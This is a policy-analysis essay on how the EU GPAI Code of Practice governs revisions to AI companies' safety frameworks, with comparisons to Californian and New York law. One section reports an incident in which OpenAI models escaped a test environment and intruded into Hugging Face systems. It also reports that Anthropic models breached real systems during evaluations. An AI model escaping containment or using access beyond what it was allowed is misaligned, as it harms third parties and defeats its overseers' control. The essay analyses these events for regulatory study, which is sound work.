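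The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, shows how lawyers might develop such an argument. It concerns Commitment 8, on who in a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study considers the text's ordinary meaning, the surrounding provisions and related law, and the rule's purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law: proportionality, and *effet utile*, which favours a reading that gives a rule practical effect. Finally, it compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries and turns the results into a checklist.

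No comparable study of Commitments 1 and 4, on frameworks and acceptable risk, seems to have appeared by early December 2026. These commitments may need one more than Commitment 8 does, because Commitment 8 describes an arrangement that the Code presumes to be sufficient, while Commitment 4 contains no example for companies to copy.

If lawyers read Commitment 4 in the same way, its ordinary meaning favours the company, because the glossary says that signatories define the acceptance criteria in their frameworks and use them to decide whether systemic risks are acceptable. The surrounding provisions are less favourable. The stated purpose of a framework is to ensure that systemic risks "are acceptable", which requires more than the company's belief that they are. Article 55 also requires the company to mitigate systemic risks, whatever its framework contains.

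The AI Office's best argument is *effet utile*, the principle that EU law should be read in a way that gives it practical effect. If a company could raise a tier whenever a model was about to reach it, Measure 4.2 would never stop a release. The company's determination that a risk is acceptable should therefore count only if it has justified its criteria properly and left a real safety margin.

Purpose can also help companies, because the Code's objectives refer to Article 1 of the Act and include innovation and a well-functioning internal market as well as a high level of protection. Another recital requires risk assessment and mitigation to be proportionate. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible but uncertain legal category. In *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026), the commentary's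 general editor, Christoph Winter, similarly writes that many of the Act's most consequential provisions on frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

A test from ordinary safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", could make the purpose more concrete. Under this test, a company must keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the test with the Act's ideas of the state of the art and acceptable residual risk. The test would make it difficult for Larkfield to remove a cheap filter that already works, whatever its tier. It would be less useful for a safeguard that nobody has built yet, such as protection against state-level theft, because people would dispute both its cost and its benefit.

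### What a provider would have to justify

Suppose Larkfield has signed the Code, and its next model makes novices two and a half times as good at planning how to produce a pathogen. Larkfield raises its tier's threshold from "twice" to "three times" and plans to release the model without the filter.

Larkfield would have to justify the new tier to the AI Office in its framework. It would also have to give the Office a Model Report, a separate document about the particular model, explaining in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable, including the safety margin. The report must also describe how Larkfield decided to proceed and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Larkfield would not have to give the public the same detail, because the Code requires published summaries only where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

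The AI Office could start with the margin. Suppose 4 of the 20 volunteers without the model produced a workable plan, compared with 10 of the 20 who had it. The ratio is 2.5, but with such small groups a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 6.7. The model might therefore not help at all, or it might be far above the new tier. If the success rates stayed the same, Larkfield would need about 580 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 3. Larger groups would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance, and the margin also has to allow for abilities that the testers failed to draw out.

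The AI Office could also ask Larkfield what had changed since the previous version of the framework, in which Larkfield explained why a model past the "twice as well" threshold needed the filter. Larkfield would have a reasonable answer if new experiments showed that novices with good plans still fail in the laboratory, but not if it had learned only that its next model would cross the old threshold.

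Even if the tier were justified, that would not settle whether Larkfield could drop the filter. The Code requires signatories to apply appropriate safeguards throughout a model's life and does not exempt models below a tier. Larkfield would therefore need a separate reason to remove a working safeguard it already had.

A comparison with other companies would be harder to use. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks, and that their results are hard to compare because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A result of "three times as well" in Larkfield's trial might represent less danger than a result of "twice as well" in Osterby's. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people, and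 a named response for each capability threshold. Some of its recommendations would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

If Larkfield ran a much larger trial, produced the laboratory evidence and kept some other safeguards, the AI Office would have trouble rejecting the new tier, because the Code prescribes no figure. The third premise, that providers cannot lower the content by revising the document, is therefore sound when a company moves a tier without evidence, but much weaker when the company has a plausible argument. A company with billions of dollars at stake can usually find one, so a lot depends on how well the regulator can test it.

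#### Lowering the standard without a revision

A company that defines a risk tier vaguely may not need to change it. If the tier is defined as "meaningful" assistance to novices, the company can decide that a ratio of 2.5 is not meaningful. The change in judgment would appear only in the Model Report, and readers would notice it only if they compared that report with earlier ones.

Choices about scoring can have the same effect. When OpenAI tested its model Astra for dangerous abilities, the model sometimes refused, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successful completions of the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, uses this as an example of a value judgment that looks like a technical method, because OpenAI chose to risk overestimating the model rather than risk missing a danger. This was the cautious choice, but another company could count refusals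 as failures and get a lower score for the same model without changing its tiers.

Martino Lena notes that the Code requires companies to justify their acceptance criteria but lets them decide what counts as an adequate justification. The article proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which companies make such judgments, and that companies explain their decision at each. The AI Office could then see which companies were consistently lenient. Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards, but this record would at least make it harder for a company to loosen its judgments unnoticed.

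### The argument that competitors already pose the risk

Suppose Osterby already sells an unfiltered model that makes novices three times as good. Larkfield might also defend its release by arguing that its model would add almost nothing to the danger, because anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from Osterby.

This argument is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends assessing marginal risk for models whose weights anyone can download, because a model that only reproduces cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. Companies have used versions of this idea in their thresholds. Meta's voluntary policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), places a model at the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the company's threat scenarios.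 Once Osterby's model enables a scenario, a later model arguably cannot enable it uniquely. OpenAI's voluntary threshold instead compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release does not change the baseline.

The Code gives the argument some support. Measure 4.2 concerns risks "stemming from the model", and Larkfield could reply that harm which would have happened anyway does not stem from its model. The Code also lists market analyses of other models' capabilities among the information a company can gather about a risk. If Osterby's model is just as useful to an attacker, a filter on Larkfield's model alone may prevent very little.

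But Osterby can make the same argument. Suppose the yearly chance of a major biological attack is 1 in 1,000 with neither model on the market, 3 in 1,000 with just one, and 3.1 in 1,000 with both. Larkfield calculates that releasing its model adds only 0.1 in 1,000. When Osterby next reviews its own model, it finds that withdrawing it would remove only 0.1 in 1,000, because Larkfield's would still be available. Together the models have added 2.1 in 1,000, but the companies have counted only 0.2 between them, and each has found its own share acceptable.

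The Act's definitions provide a stronger argument against marginal reasoning. They tie systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so they are meant to cover several companies with similar models, and the Act places the same duties on each. If matching a competitor made a risk acceptable, almost no company except the leader would have to mitigate it. Rejecting marginal reasoning therefore seems the better interpretation, although the Code does not explicitly rule it out.

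Marginal risk is also hard to measure. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools, and that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm may follow later. It would allow lighter measures for models well below the frontier but still calls for standardised evaluations of models at the frontier. Larkfield's model would be in the second group.

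A signatory therefore cannot use a clause about competitors, such as the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as an exception to Measure 4.2. It can keep the clause in its voluntary policy and consider competitors' models when it estimates a risk. But if it still finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed, whatever its competitors have done. If Larkfield's case relied on Osterby's unfiltered model, Larkfield would also have to state in its Model Report that the case would fail if Osterby added a filter. Once Osterby added one, Larkfield would have to reassess its own model.

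### Similarly safe or safer models

The Code lets a company rely on an earlier model only when its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than that reference model. The company can then skip outside evaluation and sometimes the six-monthly reports, but it must still determine that the risks are acceptable. The rule therefore reduces the evidence required without replacing Measure 4.2.

A company might try to turn the small capability gains that the rule allows into a large one by comparing model B with model A, then model C with model B, and so on. Samwald and colleagues seem to have prevented this by requiring that a newer reference model has itself been through the full assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it would probably not qualify. Models from before the Code are exempt from that condition, but they are now well behind the frontier. If a reference model loses its status, the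 company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

Larkfield could hardly use Osterby's model as its reference, because Larkfield would need "sufficient visibility" into the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes that a company has this visibility into its own models, but into another company's model only if it has access to everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A competitor normally lacks that access to a closed model. Osterby's model would also be ineligible if there were reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable, and Larkfield's own complaint that Osterby sells dangerous help without a filter would be such a ground.

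## How a provider may revise its framework

A signatory of the Code may revise its framework at any time without the AI Office's permission, but it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new text within days. These duties are relevant to the argument for EU law, which depends on the premises that companies cannot lower the required content by revising the document and that someone would notice if they tried.

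### When a company must reassess its framework

Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to update its framework "as appropriate", so that the document stays accurate and "at least state-of-the-art". The company must also assess the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market. Samwald and colleagues require an earlier assessment if the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, or will do so. They give three examples:

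- The company is about to change how it develops models, and the change could foreseeably make a model's risks unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving the company's own models or similar ones, probably indicates that the risks of one of its models are unacceptable.
- A model's risks have changed materially or are likely to, perhaps because a safeguard has become less effective or the model has gained new abilities.

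The wording of the annual deadline is slightly ambiguous. The more natural reading is that each model has its own deadline and the earliest one applies. If each new release instead reset the deadline, and Larkfield released a model every four months, its assessment would never be due.

The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. To assess adequacy, the company considers whether the framework suits the risks of its models, given how it develops and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it lists each time it failed to follow the framework since the last assessment, explains why, and works out what it must do to keep following it. If further failures are likely, it must make a remediation plan.

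A company that breaks one of its rules has to record the breach, but not if it has already deleted the rule. A company that expects to miss a commitment therefore has some reason to edit it first.

The Code does not require the company to send the assessment to the AI Office. But the company must keep track of the key decisions in its risk management and be able to show them on request, so the AI Office could probably obtain the assessment by asking for it.

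### The changelog and the notice to the AI Office

Each update needs a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated", with a version number and a date. Because this applies to "any update", a company can't leave out a change it considers minor.

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI left at least four loosened commitments out of their notices of revision. All four were in voluntary policies, to which Measure 1.3 does not apply. If the companies had made the same changes in a framework under the Code, they would have had to list each one in the changelog and give a reason for it.

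The Code does not specify how detailed the changelog must be or require a company to state whether a change loosens its framework. Anthropic noted that its rewritten threshold for novel weapons would "better track the threat model of concern", which gives a reason for the change but hardly describes it, so the AI Office could object to such an entry under the Code.

The AI Office can compare the two texts itself instead of relying on the changelog. Under Measure 1.4, a signatory gives it unredacted access to each update within five business days after the update is "confirmed". An update is confirmed once it has the approvals required by the company's own procedures, which the framework must describe. The AI Office therefore learns of an update after the company has adopted it.

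Another rule may give the AI Office more time. A signatory must confirm its framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. If this rule covers revised versions, the AI Office should normally have any new text about a week before the company releases a model under it. The rule would then also prevent some last-minute edits, such as when Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model it covered. But the rule may apply only to the framework a company has when it first notifies the Commission of a model. In that case, a company could confirm a looser text and release a later model under it on the same day.

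### What the Code does not forbid

The Code contains no procedure for approving a revision and no express ban on lowering a commitment. One recital says that what companies tell the AI Office about future developments is "subject to change", which a company could cite if it dropped a safeguard it had only planned. But another sets an expectation of "regular updates in response to improving and emerging model capabilities", which suggests that revisions should mainly serve to keep up with growing risks.

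The main limit on weakening a framework is the duty to keep it at least state of the art. This duty applies after every update, so a framework that falls below the standard breaches it even if the changelog explains the change well.

This limit applies to the framework as a whole, so a company can argue that an improvement in one part makes up for a loss in another. It offers little help with risk tiers, because research has not established where they should be set. It also does not protect a commitment that goes beyond the state of the art, such as a promise to use a safeguard that nobody else considers necessary.

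The third premise is therefore false as stated. Measure 1.3 requires a company to give notice when it revises its framework, and it sets a minimum that rises as methods improve. A company can still weaken its framework, provided that the revised version meets the Code's minimum and the state of the art.

### A downward edit from start to finish

Larkfield, a signatory, promises in its framework to give hired testers two weeks to attack its biological weapons filter before it releases a model that needs one. It plans to release such a model on Monday 15 March 2027, but in late February it learns that the testers are not free until 10 March. The framework would then require it to wait until 24 March, so Larkfield decides to change "two weeks" to "three days".

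Larkfield should first carry out an assessment. It has reasonable grounds to believe that it will break its own rule if it keeps to the release date, and an expected breach is enough to require one. Its plan to change the rule should not exempt it, because that would make the adherence check pointless, and the Code's recitals call for an interpretation that serves risk mitigation. But nobody outside the company knows about the problem yet, so only its own staff can insist on the assessment.

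Larkfield has to ask in the assessment whether three days of testing suits the models it will have over the next year. Suppose testers found 27 of 30 flaws in the first three days of earlier two-week tests. Larkfield could reasonably say that most of the benefit comes early. But the executive who monitors risk management, independently of research and products, is well placed to point out that one of the other three flaws let any user past the filter.

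The revision receives final approval on 1 March. Larkfield decided in advance who must approve it, so this step is a serious check only if the approvers include someone with a reason to refuse, such as a board committee. The changelog entry reads: "External testing period shortened from two weeks to three days, because testers find most flaws early." The stated reason is true, but the entry omits the scheduling problem that prompted the change.

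The AI Office must receive the new text by 8 March. It is the first outside body that can notice the change, and it has a week before the release. It cannot veto the revision, but it can ask for the records behind the change, which may reveal the scheduling problem. It can also argue that three days is too short to show that the filter is "sufficiently robust" against attack, as the Code requires. If the Code's 20 business days for most evaluations also applies to attacks on a filter, even Larkfield's old rule fell short.

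If nobody at the AI Office reads the text that week, the next chance is the Model Report, due by the release on 15 March. Larkfield must describe the filter and its limitations there and explain how it meets the robustness requirement. However, a company the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed but need not describe the safeguards. The AI Office might therefore receive those details three weeks after the public receives the model.

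After the release, outside evaluators or users may get past the filter. Larkfield could then have to update the Model Report and reassess the framework, but only in response to the consequences of the edit, not the edit itself. If nothing goes wrong, the next annual assessment will compare Larkfield's conduct with the new rule and find that the company gave its testers the three days it had promised.

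The premise that someone would notice a loosened framework holds in this example if the AI Office compares the two versions promptly. If the framework had promised only "adequate time", Larkfield could have made the same cut without revising the framework or adding a changelog entry.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents tested the rules on early assessments by breaking into Hugging Face. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, including the flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's production systems. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act, but the Code's commitments already applied to OpenAI as a signatory.

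The intrusion fits the example about serious incidents. The Code's incident reporting rules cover a "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyberattacks, and require an initial report within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. An incident triggers an assessment only if it probably indicates that a model's risks are unacceptable. OpenAI could argue that the danger came from its test environment, which it could repair, rather than the models. But the Code covers risks during development as well as after release, and the models had defeated the safeguard meant to contain them.

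The example about changed risks applies even more clearly. On 7 August, OpenAI found that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, which pointed to a material change in what its models could do. OpenAI had also underestimated the model behind the intrusion and was not monitoring it, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose account Constantin reported. The example about new development methods fits less well, because OpenAI changed how it trains models in order to reduce the risk.

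OpenAI's own statements make it hard to deny that an assessment was due. In August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", its voluntary policy. In May, it had introduced its compliance framework as applying the relevant parts of that policy. If the policy needed extending, the compliance framework probably did too.

Other companies may also have had to reassess, because the Code covers incidents involving "similar models". Anthropic had a more direct reason because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

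#### Whether a revision followed

OpenAI changed its practice quickly. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release, isolated its research systems more strictly, and required a new form of monitoring when models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or evaluations. It estimated that the monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. By November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI was monitoring all internal tool use by its models.

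OpenAI's written frameworks changed much more slowly. In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but on 1 September it was still applying the April 2025 version to Astra. In late September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the safety evidence developers should have before continuing a frontier training run. OpenAI added that it was still working on a framework to codify these practices. No new version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

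The compliance framework, the one the Code governs, also shows no public sign of revision. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published terms, recorded only formatting changes to the framework's web page in September. OpenAI might still have sent the AI Office a new version of the full text without changing the public document.

It is also difficult to say that OpenAI is late. A company must update its framework "without undue delay" after an assessment, but the Code sets no number of days for finishing an assessment triggered by an incident. By contrast, a company must update its report on a serious incident at least every four weeks and submit a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved.

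The delay matters even though OpenAI's practice became stricter. A framework must outline the measures a company has implemented, so it should include a major new monitoring system. Until OpenAI adds the system to its framework, it could scale back the monitoring without revising the framework or recording the change in a changelog. The AI Office might still notice, because Model Reports must describe the safeguards in use, but it would have to compare reports on different models.

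### What the public can see

A provider can revise its framework without the public finding out, although the AI Office receives the full text. Under Measure 10.2, the provider has to publish only a summarised version, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make its safeguards less effective, and Measure 10.2 does not require it to mark what it has removed. If all its models count as similarly safe or safer than an earlier one, it does not have to publish a summary.

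The duty to publish extends to updates, but Measure 10.2 does not mention the changelog. Larkfield's summary might have mentioned only "external testing of safeguards", which would have remained accurate after the cut to three days. METR's (2025) example framework includes a changelog section, but a company that follows the example can still leave that section out of its public summary.

This is a considerable weakness, because outsiders found most of the quiet changes in voluntary policies. By reading public texts closely, Steven Adler noticed OpenAI's reduced testing, and Williams and Freund traced Anthropic's wider exception. Under the Code, these critics may have only two summaries to compare, and AI Office staff would have to do the work that journalists, researchers and former employees now do for free.

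Companies have reasons to keep some of the text private. Attackers could use a detailed account of a filter's limits, and a company may write more frankly for a regulator than for its competitors. But these reasons apply to particular details and rarely justify hiding the fact that a company has loosened a commitment, which it could usually disclose in a sentence.

### California and New York

American state laws take almost the opposite approach to revisions. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which copies much of it, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

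The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. The law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. If a covered company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and details that could harm security, but it must describe the redactions and explain them as far as it safely can.

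The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same rule on modifications as California's law, including the 30-day deadline. It requires companies to describe their practices "in detail", which California's does not.

| | The Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In use since August 2025 | In force | In force from January 2027 |
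| Who gets the new text | AI Office in full, the public in summary if necessary | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions |
| Changes that need a reason | Any | Material ones | Material ones |
| Deadline | Five business days after confirmation | 30 days | 30 days |
| Regular review | Every 12 months, earlier on certain grounds | At least once a year | At least once a year |
| Content | Minimum requirements, at least state of the art | A list of topics | A list of topics |
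| Breaking one's own framework | Breach of a commitment under the Code | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

If California's law applied to Larkfield, the company would have to publish its cut to three days and a justification by 31 March. That deadline is 16 days after the release, so people could use the model before Larkfield published either. Larkfield could also argue that the change was not material, since the law does not define that term (DLA Piper, 2025). It could call the change "minor", as Anthropic did when it changed its insider standard.

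If Larkfield did publish the change, customers, journalists and competitors could read it. A misleading justification would carry some legal risk, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The Californian design therefore makes weakening more visible to the public, although small changes that the Code's changelog would record for the AI Office may go unreported.

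California's law does much less to make weakening a framework difficult. A framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards and outside testing, but the company may set any threshold it likes. Larkfield could cut the testing period to three hours, and California could not object as long as Larkfield published the change, justified it honestly and followed the new rule. The law also has no equivalent of the Code's grounds for an early assessment, and the company writes its own criteria for when to update its framework.

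Liability gives a company only a limited reason to follow its own framework. California can penalise a company directly for breaking its framework, whereas a signatory that ignores its framework breaks a voluntary code, and any fine depends on showing a breach of the AI Act. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue. If the nine-day delay would cost Larkfield $20 million in sales, breaking the two-week rule and paying the maximum penalty would be far cheaper than following it, and editing the rule beforehand would avoid the penalty altogether. A company that fears liability also has a reason to promise less, or to replace "two weeks" with "adequate time".

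The Code makes it harder for a provider to weaken its framework, because the AI Office can object to an inadequate framework even if it is published, honest and faithfully followed. How much harder depends on whether the AI Office is willing to judge such a framework inadequate.

New York nearly combined a publication requirement with a limit on what developers could release. The original RAISE Act required developers to publish a safety protocol and undergo an annual independent audit, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Cooley reports that lawmakers removed the audit and the prohibition in amendments the governor signed in March 2026. But they gave the new supervisory office power to make rules, including on further reporting and publication, so it might be able to clarify which modifications are material.

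A company that operates in both California and the EU can be subject to both kinds of rule through a single document. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its full framework under Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. If OpenAI materially loosened that document, Californian law would require it to give the public a reason, and the change would still have to meet the Code's minimum. The public would not learn of changes to commitments that appear only in the fuller text that OpenAI gives the AI Office.

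## Separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy

The Code's revision rules apply to the framework that a signatory adopts under the Code and gives to the AI Office, not to the voluntary policies that Anthropic and OpenAI each keep as well. In February 2026, more than six months after the EU duties began, Anthropic removed its best-known promise from its voluntary policy. That revision is the best available test of which commitments EU law prevents companies from dropping.

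### Which companies keep two documents

When the EU duties began, Anthropic seems to have had only one public framework. On 28 August 2025, its Transparency Hub, a web page about its commitments, described the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) but no compliance framework. Outsiders therefore assessed the voluntary policy against the Code. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared version 2.2 of the RSP and the policies of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code's Measure 4.2.

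Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. It introduced the document as its framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements" and kept the RSP as a voluntary statement of best practice. When Anthropic later announced version 3.0 of the RSP, it listed the EU Code among the requirements that its public documents address, including the compliance framework.

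OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its own compliance framework, the Frontier Governance Framework. It still calls the voluntary Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says the voluntary policy includes practices beyond what the law requires. The two documents are not fully separate, because the compliance framework refers to an appendix of the voluntary policy for details of how OpenAI approves releases. OpenAI could change those details without editing the compliance framework. But *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (OpenAI, 2026) cites both documents as evidence of the company's support for the Code, so OpenAI would find it hard to tell the AI Office that the voluntary one is irrelevant.

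Microsoft and xAI seem to use one document for both legal compliance and voluntary policy. The evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compares successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, commitment by commitment. In its February 2026 changelog, Microsoft attributed one change to its "regulatory obligations", and xAI's June 2026 text uses the Code's terms for accepting risk. Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework again in 2026, but it is not public whether the company gives the AI Office that text or another one.

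Meta has not signed the Code. It revised its voluntary policy in 2026 and now calls it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, according to the reference list of *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Amazon is not among the seven developers for which Zhu found more than one version of a framework, so it has no revision to examine. Mistral had published no framework by late 2025, so the Code had no voluntary policy to weaken and can only add commitments. As a signatory, Mistral must write a framework for the AI Office if it has a model with systemic risk, though the public may never see it.

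### How the paired documents differ

The compliance frameworks cover more kinds of risk than the voluntary policies. Anthropic's compliance framework covers all four that the Code specifies. Automated research is the only category that Anthropic names solely in the RSP, although some of its risks could fall under loss of control.

OpenAI's compliance framework also covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than "severe" harm in its voluntary policy.

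OpenAI's two documents state their main thresholds in almost the same words but differ more on safeguards. In the public compliance framework, OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss of control. It promises measures "proportionate to the level of risk" but does not link any tier to particular safeguards. The Code requires a signatory to outline the safeguards for each tier, so the full text OpenAI gives the AI Office should contain them. In the RSP, by contrast, Anthropic names the safeguards it will keep or improve.

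OpenAI's compliance framework has a firmer rule for stopping than its Preparedness Framework. Under the compliance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. The rule has no exception for competitors' conduct, while the Preparedness Framework does. Anthropic's voluntary policy is also weaker on this point, because its promises to delay a model depend on where its competitors stand. However, OpenAI's rule mentions only deployment, and Measure 4.2 also covers development.

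The voluntary policy gives the public earlier notice of revisions. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to its compliance framework, and the company promises to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days. Zhu reports that Anthropic's compliance framework has a similar 30-day rule, with wording that closely follows the Californian law.

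Anthropic made each commitment below in its voluntary policy. The second column gives the nearest requirement that would remain under the Code if Anthropic withdrew that commitment.

| Commitment in the RSP | What the Code would still require |
|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Reports on models to the AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
| Publish safety goals and report progress on them | Nothing comparable |
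| Get approval from the board and the Trust if a decision relies heavily on competitors' risks | Oversight by a suitable body |
| Keep at least the present ASL-3 protections | Appropriate safeguards, mostly of the company's choosing |
| Have an outsider review heavily redacted reports on the most capable models | Independent evaluation of models, with two exceptions |
| Delay a highly capable model if clearly ahead | No proceeding while risk is unacceptable, whoever is ahead |
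| Publish a revised policy by the day it takes effect | Full text of the compliance framework to the AI Office within five business days |

If Anthropic stopped publishing Risk Reports, the public would lose more information than regulators would. Williams and Freund note that the reports contain broadly the same information companies are expected to give authorities in California and the EU.

### The February 2026 revision under EU law

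Anthropic did not violate the Code by removing the pause commitment, because the Code does not require voluntary policies to include any particular commitments. As a signatory, Anthropic still had to assess the risks it had just removed from the RSP, proceed only with models whose risks it judged acceptable, meet the Code's minimum security requirements, and report any changes to its compliance framework to the AI Office.

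Anthropic was no longer committed to protecting its future models against theft by state-level attackers, or to writing an "affirmative case" at the lower automated research threshold. The Code does not clearly require that level of protection, and Anthropic can choose the form of the affirmative case.

Zhu found that version 3.0 of the RSP materially changed 60 existing commitments and added 26. Zhu judged that 4 of the 60 became stronger and that 56 became weaker, disappeared or moved elsewhere. Those that disappeared include promises to delete a model's weights if Anthropic could not protect them adequately and to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu counted a commitment as moved if it survived only in another document or among recommendations, and found only eight of those across all seven developers. The compliance framework can therefore have preserved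 at most a few of the commitments that left the RSP.

These counts give small and large losses equal weight. Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human coder. The result is still lopsided enough that moderate errors would not reverse it.

#### The pause commitment beside Measure 4.2

The removed commitment and Measure 4.2 both depend on whether Anthropic judges risk to be "acceptable", but the old policy specified some of what an acceptable risk required. Under version 2.2, Anthropic promised to monitor a model's abilities during its first stage of training and, if they matched those of a model that needed the ASL-3 Security Standard, to pause training until the standard was in place. An employee could check whether Anthropic had kept that promise by asking whether the security measures existed, whereas under Measure 4.2 they would have to ask whether Anthropic had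 judged the risk acceptable and had good reasons.

The Code can still forbid something that the new voluntary policy allows. Anthropic writes that it will admit when a model poses significant absolute risks, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. It can then go ahead if its board and the Trust approve. Suppose a future Risk Report calls a model's absolute risk high and justifies the release by the model's benefits and by what competitors are doing. In its report to the AI Office, Anthropic would have to explain why the risk was acceptable. The two reports would not necessarily contradict each other, because a high risk might be acceptable under Anthropic's criteria, but the AI Office could compare them and question Anthropic.

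This check has a drawback. Measure 4.2 gives a signatory a reason not to call a risk unacceptable, much as the old RSP gave Anthropic a reason not to declare a threshold crossed. Anthropic may also write its public Risk Reports less frankly if it expects the AI Office to use them against it, and frankness was one of the main benefits it offered in place of the pause commitment.

#### What happened to the compliance framework

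Anthropic also revised the document that the law covers as its voluntary policy changed. According to Zhu, the document's changelog shows that Anthropic revised the tiers on 2 March 2026, six days after version 3.0 took effect, and updated the document again on 8 June and 24 July to follow changes to the RSP.

It is unclear whether these revisions weakened the compliance framework. Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosts them, so readers cannot check its summary of the changes against the old texts. Version 3.4 of the RSP, which took effect on 8 July, narrowed the automated research threshold. If the compliance framework had a similar threshold, the July update may have narrowed that too. The AI Office could find out, because it is entitled to every version in full.

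No regulator seems to have commented publicly on version 3.0 or on the changes to the compliance framework. The Commission could not enforce the rules until August, and the AI Office may have asked questions privately, so the silence does not mean that the Commission approved.

### Whether the separation does harm

Keeping the documents separate is defensible because it lets a company publish goals it might miss without risking a fine. Anthropic's plans include "moonshot" security projects that may fail, and a lawyer would probably advise against promising them in a document that a regulator enforces. Anthropic also writes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to its compliance documents. It can therefore discuss dangers that lawmakers have not defined.

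Part of the defence is about honesty. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and used its exception for competitors' conduct. That would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They prefer an open statement of limits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is more critical of the result but agrees that openly breaking a commitment now is better than silently breaking it later.

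The opposing argument is that separation leaves the strongest promises in the document that the law does not cover. When Anthropic introduced its compliance framework, it wrote that California's law ensured that "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". The commitments it meant were transparency practices, such as publishing a framework, and they remain in place. Two months later, Anthropic gave up the pause commitment, which was in its voluntary policy. It did so openly, but not because the law required it.

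Anthropic's voluntary policy became more informative but less demanding once its compliance framework existed, which suggests that separation did not mainly free companies to be ambitious. Separation may still have prevented a larger loss, because a company with only one document may cut it back to the legal minimum. In February 2026, Microsoft went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to discussing them at least every twelve. The changelog entry that Zhu quotes refers to "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The Code and the Californian law both require an annual review, so Microsoft appears to have lowered a voluntary commitment to match a legal minimum.

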